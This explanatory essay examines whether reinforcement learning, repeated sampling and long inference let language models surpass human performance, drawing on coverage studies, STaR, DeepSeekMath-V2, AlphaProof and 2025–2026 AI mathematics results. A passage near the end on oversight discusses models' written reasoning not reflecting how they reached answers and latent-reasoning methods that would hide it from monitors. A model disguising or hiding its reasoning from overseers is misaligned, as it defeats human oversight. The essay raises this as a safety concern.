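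Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that base models can guess correct answers. They removed the AIME problems that the base model sometimes got right without any reasoning, which left 18, and the curves kept their shape. They then read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The pattern was similar in programming, where the results are harder to explain by luck because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by chance. Guessing therefore inflates the base models' AIME scores, but it probably doesn't account for the whole effect.

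Another objection is that a model's own coverage may understate what it learned. Zhang and colleagues tested this by combining the base and trained models. The base model wrote each solution, but wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the system used the trained model's choice. This replaced about 4 percent of the tokens and produced about 90 percent of the gain from training. At 256 attempts, the combination covered 67.5 percent of the problems, 6 points more than either model alone. Only the lead over the trained model is statistically significant, though the lead over the base model comes close. The combined system has to run both models for every token, so it is useful for studying the gain but isn't a practical method.

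Some of what the trained model contributed was trivial. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" produced 35 percent of the gain, presumably because that opening tends to precede careful solutions in the model's training text. Later choices mattered more, and simple rules couldn't replace them, because reinforcement learning had taught the model where checking its work was useful. The trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per solution, while the base model rarely does. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places instead, accuracy fell from 10.0 to 4.5 percent.

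The same experiments test whether training only makes the base model's likely answers more likely. *Power sampling* does this directly, by favouring whole answers that have a high probability under the base model, much as a low temperature favours likely tokens. On the easier MATH problems it achieved 18 to 27 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning, depending on the model, and on the AIME it brought no consistent gain. A verifier adds information that the base model's probabilities don't contain, because it can reward a correct answer that had a low probability.

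### Problems the base model never solved

*ProRL*, which Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2025, makes the best-known claim that longer training can extend coverage. They began with a small model distilled from R1 and trained it for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. Like DeepSeek, they penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy, which they replaced periodically. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model failed however many attempts it made. Coverage tended to grow more where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics problems that the starting model already handled well, coverage stayed the same or shrank.

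This fits Yue and colleagues' results better than the two titles suggest. Their models trained on mathematics that the base model had already seen a lot of, while logic puzzles in an unfamiliar format leave more to learn. It also matters that *ProRL* began with a distilled model. When Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight model distilled from R1, it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, and they believe distillation really does extend a model's ability. But the solutions that were new to the distilled model came from a larger one, whose own base model may already have been able to produce them.

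Cai and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with the hardest problems because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. With 16 attempts per group and a success rate of one in a thousand, every attempt fails in 98 percent of groups. In each round of their method, they look for problems that the model solves only after many attempts, or not at all in 256. They give the model a teacher model's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then return to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average coverage at 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The result shows that a little outside help can extend the range of problems that self-training reaches, but it can't show that self-training would have reached them without that help.

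Part of the dispute is about words. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so no solution is strictly absent from a base model, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in 100,000 to one in ten. One could describe this as making a rare success common, but for anyone with an ordinary budget the trained model can do something new, because a thousand attempts with the base model would have only a 1 percent chance of finding a solution.

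### Whether the loop can compound

Expert iteration became powerful in Go because each round began with a better player. Language models can improve in the same way if solving some problems helps them solve harder ones. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a thousand attempts will almost certainly fail. If training on easier, related problems raises that chance to one in a thousand, the next thousand attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing a solution. Once the model finds one, it can train on the problem directly.

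Zelikman and colleagues observed this on a small scale when they taught GPT-J to add. The original model got fewer than 1 percent of two-digit sums right and almost no longer ones. Without hints, it improved in stages, doing poorly at each length until it had learned the previous one. After 16 rounds with hints, it got 89.5 percent of sums with up to five digits right. When they later introduced longer sums, it also solved many with nine or ten digits, longer than any in its training. Addition is an ideal case because longer sums use the same steps as shorter ones, but the result still shows that a model's coverage before training isn't a fixed limit on what the loop can teach it.

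Small changes can also compound across rounds. Picking the best of 16 answers can make any given answer at most 16 times more likely. If a model learned to reproduce that selection perfectly and repeated the process ten times, the limit would rise to $16^{10}$, or about a trillion. The original human-derived prior therefore constrains the tenth round far less than the first. To reach that limit, a better answer would have to appear among the samples in every round, and a verifier would have to identify it.

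When a Go program plays itself, one side wins every game, so there are always successes and failures to compare, however strong the program becomes. A fixed set of problems does not guarantee this mix. If a problem is too hard, every attempt fails, and once the model solves a problem 99 percent of the time, all attempts succeed in 85 percent of groups of 16. The model learns little from either result. To keep improving, it needs a continuing supply of problems that it solves some of the time, each with an answer that a program can check.

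Yue and colleagues point out that a Go program chooses among a few hundred moves and can learn from random play, whereas a random string of words is almost never a proof. A language model therefore needs the prior it learned from human text to achieve its first successes, but that prior also directs nearly all of its attempts towards familiar kinds of reasoning. Yue and colleagues suggest better methods of exploration, and training in which a model acts over many turns and learns from how its environment responds.

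Outside mathematics and programming, the main obstacle is checking answers, which *SARL* (2026) calls a "bottleneck of verifiability". Zelikman and colleagues suggested using a majority vote among many answers where no answer key exists, but this would also train the model on its most common mistakes. Even a correct answer doesn't show that the model reached it by the reasoning it wrote. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer changes when researchers cut its reasoning short, and whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably improve either measure. Training on successes can also make a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right, which *EpiCaR* (2026) says often happens with STaR. These are serious gaps for Christiano's plan to amplify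 and distil a model without losing its good intentions, because an answer key doesn't check the model's reasoning or intentions.

### Reasoning models as a source of training data

In January 2025 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued on the forum LessWrong that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. Each problem o1 solves can become an example for the next model. If o1 reached the answer after several dead ends, the developer can remove them and train on the clean solution, so the next model reaches the answer more directly. Branwen was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, the most expensive version of o1, at all, when it could have used the same computation to train o3.

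A single user may not want to pay for a hundred attempts at a problem, but a developer pays for them only once, and every later user benefits if a new model trained on the solutions can solve similar problems in two attempts. Jones measured this trade-off between training and inference computation in Hex. The new model can then make a hundred attempts at harder problems, producing solutions to train its successor. A limit on how much computation ordinary users can afford wouldn't stop this process, since a developer can run it in private.

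DeepSeek had done something close to this within one project. To build R1, it sampled many solutions from a version partway through reinforcement learning and kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable. It then trained the original base model on these solutions and other data, before a final stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also used the same data to train the smaller Qwen and Llama models.

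If Branwen's cleaned-up solutions leave out every mistake, the new model gets no examples of how to recover from one, and long reasoning depends heavily on recovery. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) instead proposes using a STaR-like loop to teach reasoning strategies as well as solutions. Developers could train the next model on clean solutions to problems it should find easy and on complete searches for problems that will still be hard.

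Self-generated data may also help during pretraining, the earliest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) reports that a model can improve its pretraining by generating additional text from a fixed amount of human text, without help from a more capable chatbot. This result concerns general language ability and doesn't show that such a model would surpass the people who wrote the original text.

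A plan to sample heavily from a model also affects how developers should pretrain it. For a fixed amount of training computation, a smaller model can read more text. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of text per weight, but that rule ignores the cost of using the model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add it by letting $N$ be the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens and $k$ the number of attempts per problem:

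$$\text{training} \approx 6ND \qquad\qquad \text{inference per token} \approx 2Nk$$

If a developer halves $N$ and keeps both budgets the same, $D$ and $k$ each double, and the model trains on four times as many tokens per weight. The smaller model is usually worse at a single attempt, but Roberts and colleagues fitted two formulas to 106 models and found that the additional attempts make up for this. The formulas predicted that the best model for repeated sampling would be much smaller than the usual rule recommends and trained on far more text. The researchers tested this by training such models, which beat conventional ones on the same inference budget, including after fine-tuning.

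All of their models had fewer than a billion weights, and the tests were simple enough for models of that size, so it is uncertain how well the result carries over to the largest systems. They also measured coverage, which assumes someone can pick out the correct answer. That assumption is more realistic for a developer collecting solutions to problems with known answers than for a user asking a new question.

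## From contest problems to open mathematical problems, 2025–2026

Between July 2025 and October 2026, AI systems went from solving contest problems to solving some open mathematical problems. Contest problems have known solutions, time limits and hundreds of human scores for comparison, while open problems have none of these and may have no solution within anyone's reach. The systems used far more computation per problem than earlier models, but they had also received more training, and their developers seldom published both the computation budget and the failures.

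### Gold medals in 2025

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), students had two 4.5-hour sessions to write full proofs for six problems. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Of the 630 students, 67 scored at least 35, including five with perfect scores. OpenAI's model solved the first five problems but produced no solution to the sixth, according to the announcement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*.

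A post on the Lean community forum (2025) notes that OpenAI's model used no tools and had about as much time as the students, but that nobody outside OpenAI knew how much computation it did in that time. An OpenAI researcher quoted by the programmer Simon Willison said that o1 thought for seconds and this model for hours. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that Google also gave its model more thinking time, along with extra reinforcement learning on proofs, a set of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints. Neither result shows how much the longer thinking contributed by itself.

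Yichen Huang and Lin Yang came closer to measuring that in 2025, using public models with fixed weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned about 32 percent of the IMO points when it wrote 32 solutions to each problem and submitted the one it judged best. Huang and Yang had the same model write a solution, look for errors, fix them, and repeat until the solution passed several checks in a row. By their count, it then solved five of the six problems, and so did GPT-5 and Grok 4 with the same procedure. On these problems, checking and repairing a solution worked much better than choosing among separate attempts.

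In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11 in the same five hours. GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. Eleven problems needed one submission each, and the hardest needed nine. The year before, o1-ioi had used up to 50 submissions per problem at the programming Olympiad, so selection had improved greatly. OpenAI didn't say how many programs the models wrote for each one they submitted.

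### AlphaProof and training during the test

DeepMind's AlphaProof shows that a long computation at test time can include updating the network's weights. The system writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It finds them using a network and a tree search like AlphaZero's, with proof steps in place of moves. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues trained it on about 80 million formal statements that a language model had translated from ordinary mathematical text (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025).

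On its hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains during the test. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove them, trains on the proofs it finds and returns to the original problem with new weights specialised for it. Training on the variants it can already solve helps it solve slightly harder ones, much as training on short sums helped GPT-J solve longer ones in the STaR experiments.

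At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five students solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points, one short of gold. But AlphaProof took two to three days on some problems, and people had first translated the statements into Lean. In DeepMind's tests, longer search with fixed weights raised the share of problems solved, and training on variants of the problem raised it further. This further gain comes from learning, even though the training happens after the system has seen the problem.

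### DeepSeekMath-V2

AlphaProof can use Lean to reject faulty proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model that writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which has no exact checker. Many of these problems call only for a proof, so a correct final number wouldn't be enough.

DeepSeek began by training a verifier that reads a proof, lists the faults it finds and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first, experts supplied the correct scores. But a verifier can give a bad proof the right score while listing faults that don't exist, so DeepSeek also trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether the listed faults are real.

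The generator, which writes the proofs, also has to assess its own work. Apart from a requirement on format, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

where $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score and $R_{\text{self}}$ measures how accurately the generator judged its proof. A wrong proof that the model presents as correct earns nothing. If the model correctly explains why the proof fails, it earns 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the best strategy is to find the faults and repair them before finishing.

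As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new examples. DeepSeek produced these by running many checks on each new proof and using the meta-verifier to confirm the reported faults. In the last rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring. The method is expert iteration applied to checking, because the labels from many slow checks are used to train a verifier that needs fewer checks.

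For the hardest problems, the finished model used a much larger search with its weights fixed:

1. It writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times.
2. It keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its checks, preferring checks that report faults.
3. It writes a revised proof for each pair and adds the revisions to the pool.
4. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, or stops when a proof passes all 64 checks.

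If every round ran in full, a single problem could take about 8,000 proofs and half a million checks. Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks makes a weak checker much stricter. If its mistakes were independent, a checker that overlooked a certain fault 90 percent of the time would pass the faulty proof all 64 times only 0.12 percent of the time, so about ten of 8,000 such proofs would still get through.

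With this search, the model scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for North American undergraduates. It solved 11 of the 12 problems completely and the other with minor errors. The top human score was 90, but the model did not work under the students' limits of six hours and one attempt. The model also solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems. It used both the trained verifier and a huge search on the Putnam, so its score can't be credited to either alone. On a set of harder Olympiad problems, though, with its weights unchanged, the model produced better proofs when it could revise them more times.

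### The first open problems

Many of the open problems that AI systems have attempted come from Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. They vary widely in difficulty, and some stayed open only because nobody had looked at them for decades. Others had already been solved, but the website didn't list the solutions. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems, but it had actually found existing papers that Bloom hadn't seen. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

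In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a much more famous conjecture, about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than $n$, and the model showed that it can grow faster than he thought. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the proof took 18 pages in ordinary language. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof uses.

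The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel objected that an older public model could reproduce the unit distance result, which would mean OpenAI's achievement owed less to a better model than it seemed. But knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Suppose one in ten open problems is within a model's reach, and the model doesn't know whether to look for a proof or a disproof. Covering every possibility takes twenty searches, while repeating a published disproof takes only one. A successful reproduction therefore shows that the older model could produce the argument once someone pointed it there, but not that it would have found the argument with a similar amount of compute when the question was open.

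OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* next presented a "selection" of ten results, each solving or substantially advancing a long-standing problem. They came from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026. According to the OpenAI statement in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, which brings the cost to about $400 per result. This excludes the cost of the problems Astra failed to solve and of writing up the results, which people did with the model.

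Lean confirmed the ten arguments. As SiliconANGLE points out, a mathematician still has to check that each formal statement matches the original question, and none of the ten had been peer reviewed by early August.

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra also reportedly proved the Cycle Double Cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture states that in any network that removing a single link cannot split in two, one can choose loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. The system ran 64 subagents in parallel for under an hour, or less than 64 agent-hours in total. One successful run gives little indication of how many runs a proof would usually take, and the proof should count as unverified until specialists or a proof checker confirm it.

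### A fixed budget for 68 problems

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, ran the best controlled test of these abilities so far. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." Bloom therefore chose the problems before any model attempted them, taking the 68 most interesting and difficult conjectures on his site that were still open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a leading journal. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean without internet access or human help.

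Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the researchers metered its spending at Sol's, and its failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each instead of the intended $300. Astra solved a third problem in the same run, but the researchers left it out of the score because it cost $405. They put the cost of the run at roughly $20,000, though the attempts must have cost nearer $37,000 at the actual prices.

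The researchers made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
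| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Since all these attempts used the same pre-release model, they give a rough idea of what longer inference adds. A limit of $100 per attempt would have left Astra with only problem 74. A limit of $300 would have added problem 126, and $700 would have covered all five. (The set-ups varied, and a model that knows it has less money may work differently.)

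Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is probably the oldest open Erdős problem. Every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any set of $n$ numbers with this property must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. In the best sets anyone had found, the largest number was about 22 percent of $2^n$. Astra proved that in large enough sets it can be below any given percentage of $2^n$, so the conjecture is false. This result is superhuman on one question by the strictest standard set out at the start, which is surpassing everything humans have produced so far.

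Repeating attempts helped much less than making them longer. The researchers made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures, between two and five at each, and all of them failed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was most likely below 2 percent. On the five solved problems, 14 of 20 attempts succeeded. At these budgets, Astra could solve a problem either fairly reliably or hardly at all, so best-of-n would add little.

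The requirement to use Lean probably makes the scores too low, because a model may find a good argument but exhaust its budget while formalising it. The choice of problems matters even more. First Proof, a test of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not published, produced much higher scores. In its second round, the best model got six or seven right (Howlett 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). Those problems all had short proofs, and the models could write their proofs in ordinary language.

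### Navier–Stokes and the October release

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that this can happen in a fluid under a smooth external force, which is one of the cases that would settle the official problem.

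About 10,000 agents running copies of a new internal model worked on the proof at once and wrote about 130 billion tokens. They found it about 88 hours after the effort began, which allows for up to a century of combined work. Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. OpenAI had set some groups of agents to prove that smooth flows never break down and others to prove the opposite. When a smaller group solved a related problem, OpenAI moved agents from other Millennium problems to this one and gave them the solution. It also shared the most useful findings between groups.

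The result took an enormous amount of inference, but OpenAI's staff also directed the search and, during the run, replaced the model with a version that had trained further. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, then spent some $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), which still called the solution "claimed" in October.

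On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of results from the same internal model. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Nearly every manuscript came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

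About 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model led to a published result, and some of those results are progress rather than full solutions. The figure of three hours per result excludes time spent on failed problems. If the model spent as long on each of those, the average would be more than 30 hours per published result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI has published the number of attempts but not which problems the model failed to solve. Some mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, in which case the 9 percent rate is weak evidence of how it would do on questions that people care about.

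Many of the results remain unverified. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error had invalidated one argument and two papers that depended on it. It revised another fourteen. At the release, 127 of the 372 problems, about a third, came with Lean proofs. By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable but some to contain serious errors.

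A correct result may also be of little interest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant and noted that only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

### Patience, selection or better weights

Bloom has attributed AI's successes on open problems to models' ability to keep working through unpromising cases that a person would abandon, and to draw on techniques from fields that few specialists combine. In a joint paper, he and Adamczewski add that even a famous problem may be solvable with a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

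The models' advantage in patience is probably the number of lines of argument they can follow in a given time, rather than the amount of time they spend. The longest successful attempt in the FrontierMath Erdős test took 84 hours, about two working weeks for a person, while mathematicians have been able to work on problem 1 since 1931. The models' breadth of knowledge seems to depend mostly on training. Adamczewski and Bloom gave them an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but such a library had made no difference in earlier tests on a different set of open conjectures.

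Astra consistently solved some problems and consistently failed at others, so selection among problems explains much more of its record than selection from many attempts at the same problem. Its ten published results cost about $400 each, while its five solutions in the Erdős test cost over $44,000 each once the failures are included. The two sets of problems differ, and the Erdős solutions had to be in Lean, but the hundredfold gap shows that the cost of a success can be very misleading when failures are left out.

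The case for better weights is stronger. Astra solved two problems in the Erdős test, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none with the same nominal budget. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because Astra solved the same two problems every time it tried them again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release. If the newer model worked on those for close to its average of three hours, further training helped more than Astra's additional attempts had. OpenAI hasn't given budgets for these problems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

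Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, had held timed sessions with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. He said that during 2026 AI systems had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

Inference still matters when a model's weights improve. Astra needed at least five hours for each of its solutions to the Erdős problems, and a quick answer probably wouldn't have produced any of them. But reasoning models like Astra have all been trained with reinforcement learning as well as on human text, so their results don't show how far a model trained only to imitate people would get in the same time.

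## Whether human-level performance is still a limit, and at what price, 2023–2026

Besides the imitation ceiling, people who expect AI to stay near human level make some weaker claims: that search can find only what the human-derived prior already allows, that people will be able to understand whatever it finds, or that superhuman work will cost too much to be common.

### Predicting people without sharing their limits

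Silver and colleagues suspected in 2017 that expert data might cap a system's skill, and DeepSeek's researchers still expected such a cap in 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had given the best-known reply for language models in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argued that some text is much harder to predict than to write.

Suppose a web page lists products of two 20-digit primes, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list started with the primes and multiplied them, but a model has to predict the factors from the product. If it can't factor, it can do little better than spread its guess over roughly $2\times10^{18}$ primes, which adds about 42 nats per entry to its training loss. A model that could factor would have almost no loss on the factors. Scientific papers raise a similar difficulty, because a model could predict the results section perfectly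 only if it could work out how the experiment came out.

This is consistent with the formula in the first section, under which a model scores best by copying the human distribution exactly. The writer knows things that aren't yet in the text, so predicting the writer's next word can take more skill than writing it did.

A model with such skill might not show it. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his mistakes. She makes those mistakes when she plays him, but she is less error-prone than he is. Someone who wanted the model's full ability would have to find a prompt whose most likely continuation is the right answer.

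Readers of the essay mostly accepted its conclusion but disputed the reasoning. One objected that the best possible score is little guide to the score a particular network will reach, which depends on its size and design. Another pointed out that ordinary human tasks also leave room for more than human intelligence, since a cleverer person would do better at nearly all of them. The argument therefore shows that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but not that any network will improve that far. Yudkowsky himself grants that GPT models won't learn to factor large numbers.

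In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander makes the related argument that people are also predictors at one level of description, since they predict what they will sense next, and that this doesn't tell us what they can or can't do. The comparison is a reply to people who dismiss language models as mere predictors. It is less useful for judging whether human-level performance is a limit, because language models learn mostly from what people have written about the world rather than from the world itself, as brains do.

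The chess model in *Transcendence* sometimes outplayed everyone in its training data, which shows that the skill of the people a model learns from isn't a strict limit. But its advantage came from averaging out mistakes that the players didn't have in common. A system trained only on human examples needs search to improve well beyond that.

### Possible for a human, but never done

In a comment on Ryan Kidd's *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025), Gwern Branwen argues that search on a fixed model raises a score immediately but soon "asymptotes hard", after which only a smarter model helps. If more search were enough, he argues, computers would have solved chess in the 1960s, since they could easily examine more positions than a grandmaster does. Yue and colleagues similarly argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's existing solutions more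 likely.

Both views leave room for superhuman results, because the prior can give some probability to an answer that no human has produced. Suppose a capable mathematician has a one-in-a-billion chance of solving some problem on each attempt, and that mathematicians have made 10,000 serious attempts. The chance that any of them succeeded is about one in 100,000. A model that copies those mathematicians exactly has the same chance per attempt, but if it makes a billion attempts and a proof checker examines them all, it has about a 63 percent chance of finding a proof. That proof would meet the strictest standard of superhuman performance because no human had found it, even though any of the mathematicians could have written it.

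Partial checks can reduce the number of attempts needed to find an improbable proof. If a proof needs nine unusual steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of being found on a given try, a checker that could confirm each step would bring the expected number of tries down from a billion to 90. The checker would have to recognise whether a step leads towards the proof, much as AlphaGo's value network estimated whether a move led towards a win, but Lean can confirm only that a step is valid.

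The claim that search is limited by the prior holds for problems that need many unlikely steps with no way to check progress. If a solution needs fifty steps and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being found, the chance of finding them all is $10^{-100}$, which no amount of hardware will overcome. The practical limit therefore depends on the checker and the budget as well as on the human examples, and it can be far above anything humans have done.

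Recent events suggest that some results were within reach of existing models before anyone asked for them. After OpenAI published ten mathematical results from Astra, the mathematician Levent Alpöge gave the same problems to Fable, a model that Anthropic had already released. He used a generic prompt and no internet access, and he said that he had five of the ten within a day, according to thezvi. He did know which problems had solutions, which saves a great deal of searching. Noam Brown, by then at OpenAI, said that Astra had failed on other major problems, but that the company hadn't spent much on each and could push inference much further. (Both models had trained on more than human text, so their priors weren't purely human-derived.)

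### Whether people can follow the results

*Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* relied on readable English to keep chains of human-like steps under control. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician quoted by thezvi, expects important mathematical results to contain ideas that people can digest. He expects them to differ in this way from the chess endings computers have found in which one side forces checkmate after more than 500 moves. Those endings may contain nothing to understand beyond the list of moves.

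Checking an argument is easier than understanding it. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a result about how quickly the chance of winning a quantum game falls when players must win many copies of it at once. Astra proved the stronger version he had left open. Yuen thought he might need an afternoon to check the calculations. But the key idea appeared abruptly in OpenAI's published account of the reasoning, and he couldn't see why anyone would have tried that approach. The account was a model's narration of its thinking, so the original reasoning may have contained more.

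How well people can follow an improvement depends on where it comes from. When a model with fixed weights reaches an answer through long written reasoning, a reader can at least look for the step that made the difference. Training on that reasoning can move the improvement into the weights, so the next model may propose the right approach at once, with no record of the alternatives its predecessor tried. AlphaGo Zero's network did this with Go moves, and Branwen's proposal to remove dead ends from training data would do the same with reasoning.

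A model's reasoning can be too long for a person to read, even when the text is readable. In ARC Prize's test of OpenAI's o3, the model wrote about 57 million tokens per puzzle in its most expensive setting. The philosopher Toby Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that one run produced as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take more than a year of full-time work. In practice, people have to trust another model to read it for them.

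Kidd expected longer reasoning to help with oversight if developers keep it in human language. Meta had already tried Coconut, a method in which the model feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of writing words. Kidd thought adopting this in leading models for a small gain in performance could be a tremendous mistake. He had also expected reinforcement learning on chains of thought to reward sound steps, but he withdrew that claim after a reader objected and now considers more of this training bad for safety. DeepSeek, for example, based R1-Zero's reward only on the result and the format, not on the reasoning.

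In 2026 developers still described written reasoning as a useful way to monitor their models. OpenAI reported that its reasoning models were poor at controlling their chains of thought when asked to, which makes it harder for them to deliberately disguise their reasoning. Developers also cautioned that the text doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer and that further training could make it less readable.

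### What a straight line on a logarithmic chart costs

When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart on which accuracy rose steadily with inference compute. The horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal step to the right stood for a multiplication of the compute. Ord explained the consequence in *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart* (2025). If a score $S$ follows a straight line on such a chart, then

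$$S = a + b\log_{10} C \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad C = 10^{(S-a)/b}$$

where $C$ is the compute and $b$ is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. Cost grows exponentially with the score. The step from $1 to $10 takes up as much of the axis as the step from $1,000 to $10,000, although the second costs a thousand times as much.

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported two results for OpenAI's o3. The model scored 75.7 percent with six samples per puzzle, at about $20 per puzzle, and 87.5 percent with 1,024 samples per puzzle and 172 times as much compute. According to Kidd, the larger run cost about $3,000 per puzzle, and paid online workers score 75 percent on average.

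More compute at inference alone took the same model from the level of a typical person to well above it. OpenAI had trained the model on many of the test's public practice puzzles, but this applies to both runs. The score rose by an average of 5.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. If that rate held, raising the score from 87.5 to 98 percent would multiply the cost by nearly a hundred, to almost $300,000 per puzzle.

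The pattern may be fairly general. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a straight line of this kind from a mathematical model in which a system moves partly at random among skills it learned in training. Any such line must end because scores cannot exceed 100 percent, and real systems often level off earlier.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that ten times more inference improves performance about as much as three to ten times more pretraining compute, with gains often levelling off after a few tenfold increases. Ord concludes that if progress comes mainly from inference, the first AI systems able to do a job as well as a person may cost more than the person's wages. Governments could then see these systems demonstrated before companies found it worthwhile to use them widely.

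### How quickly the price falls

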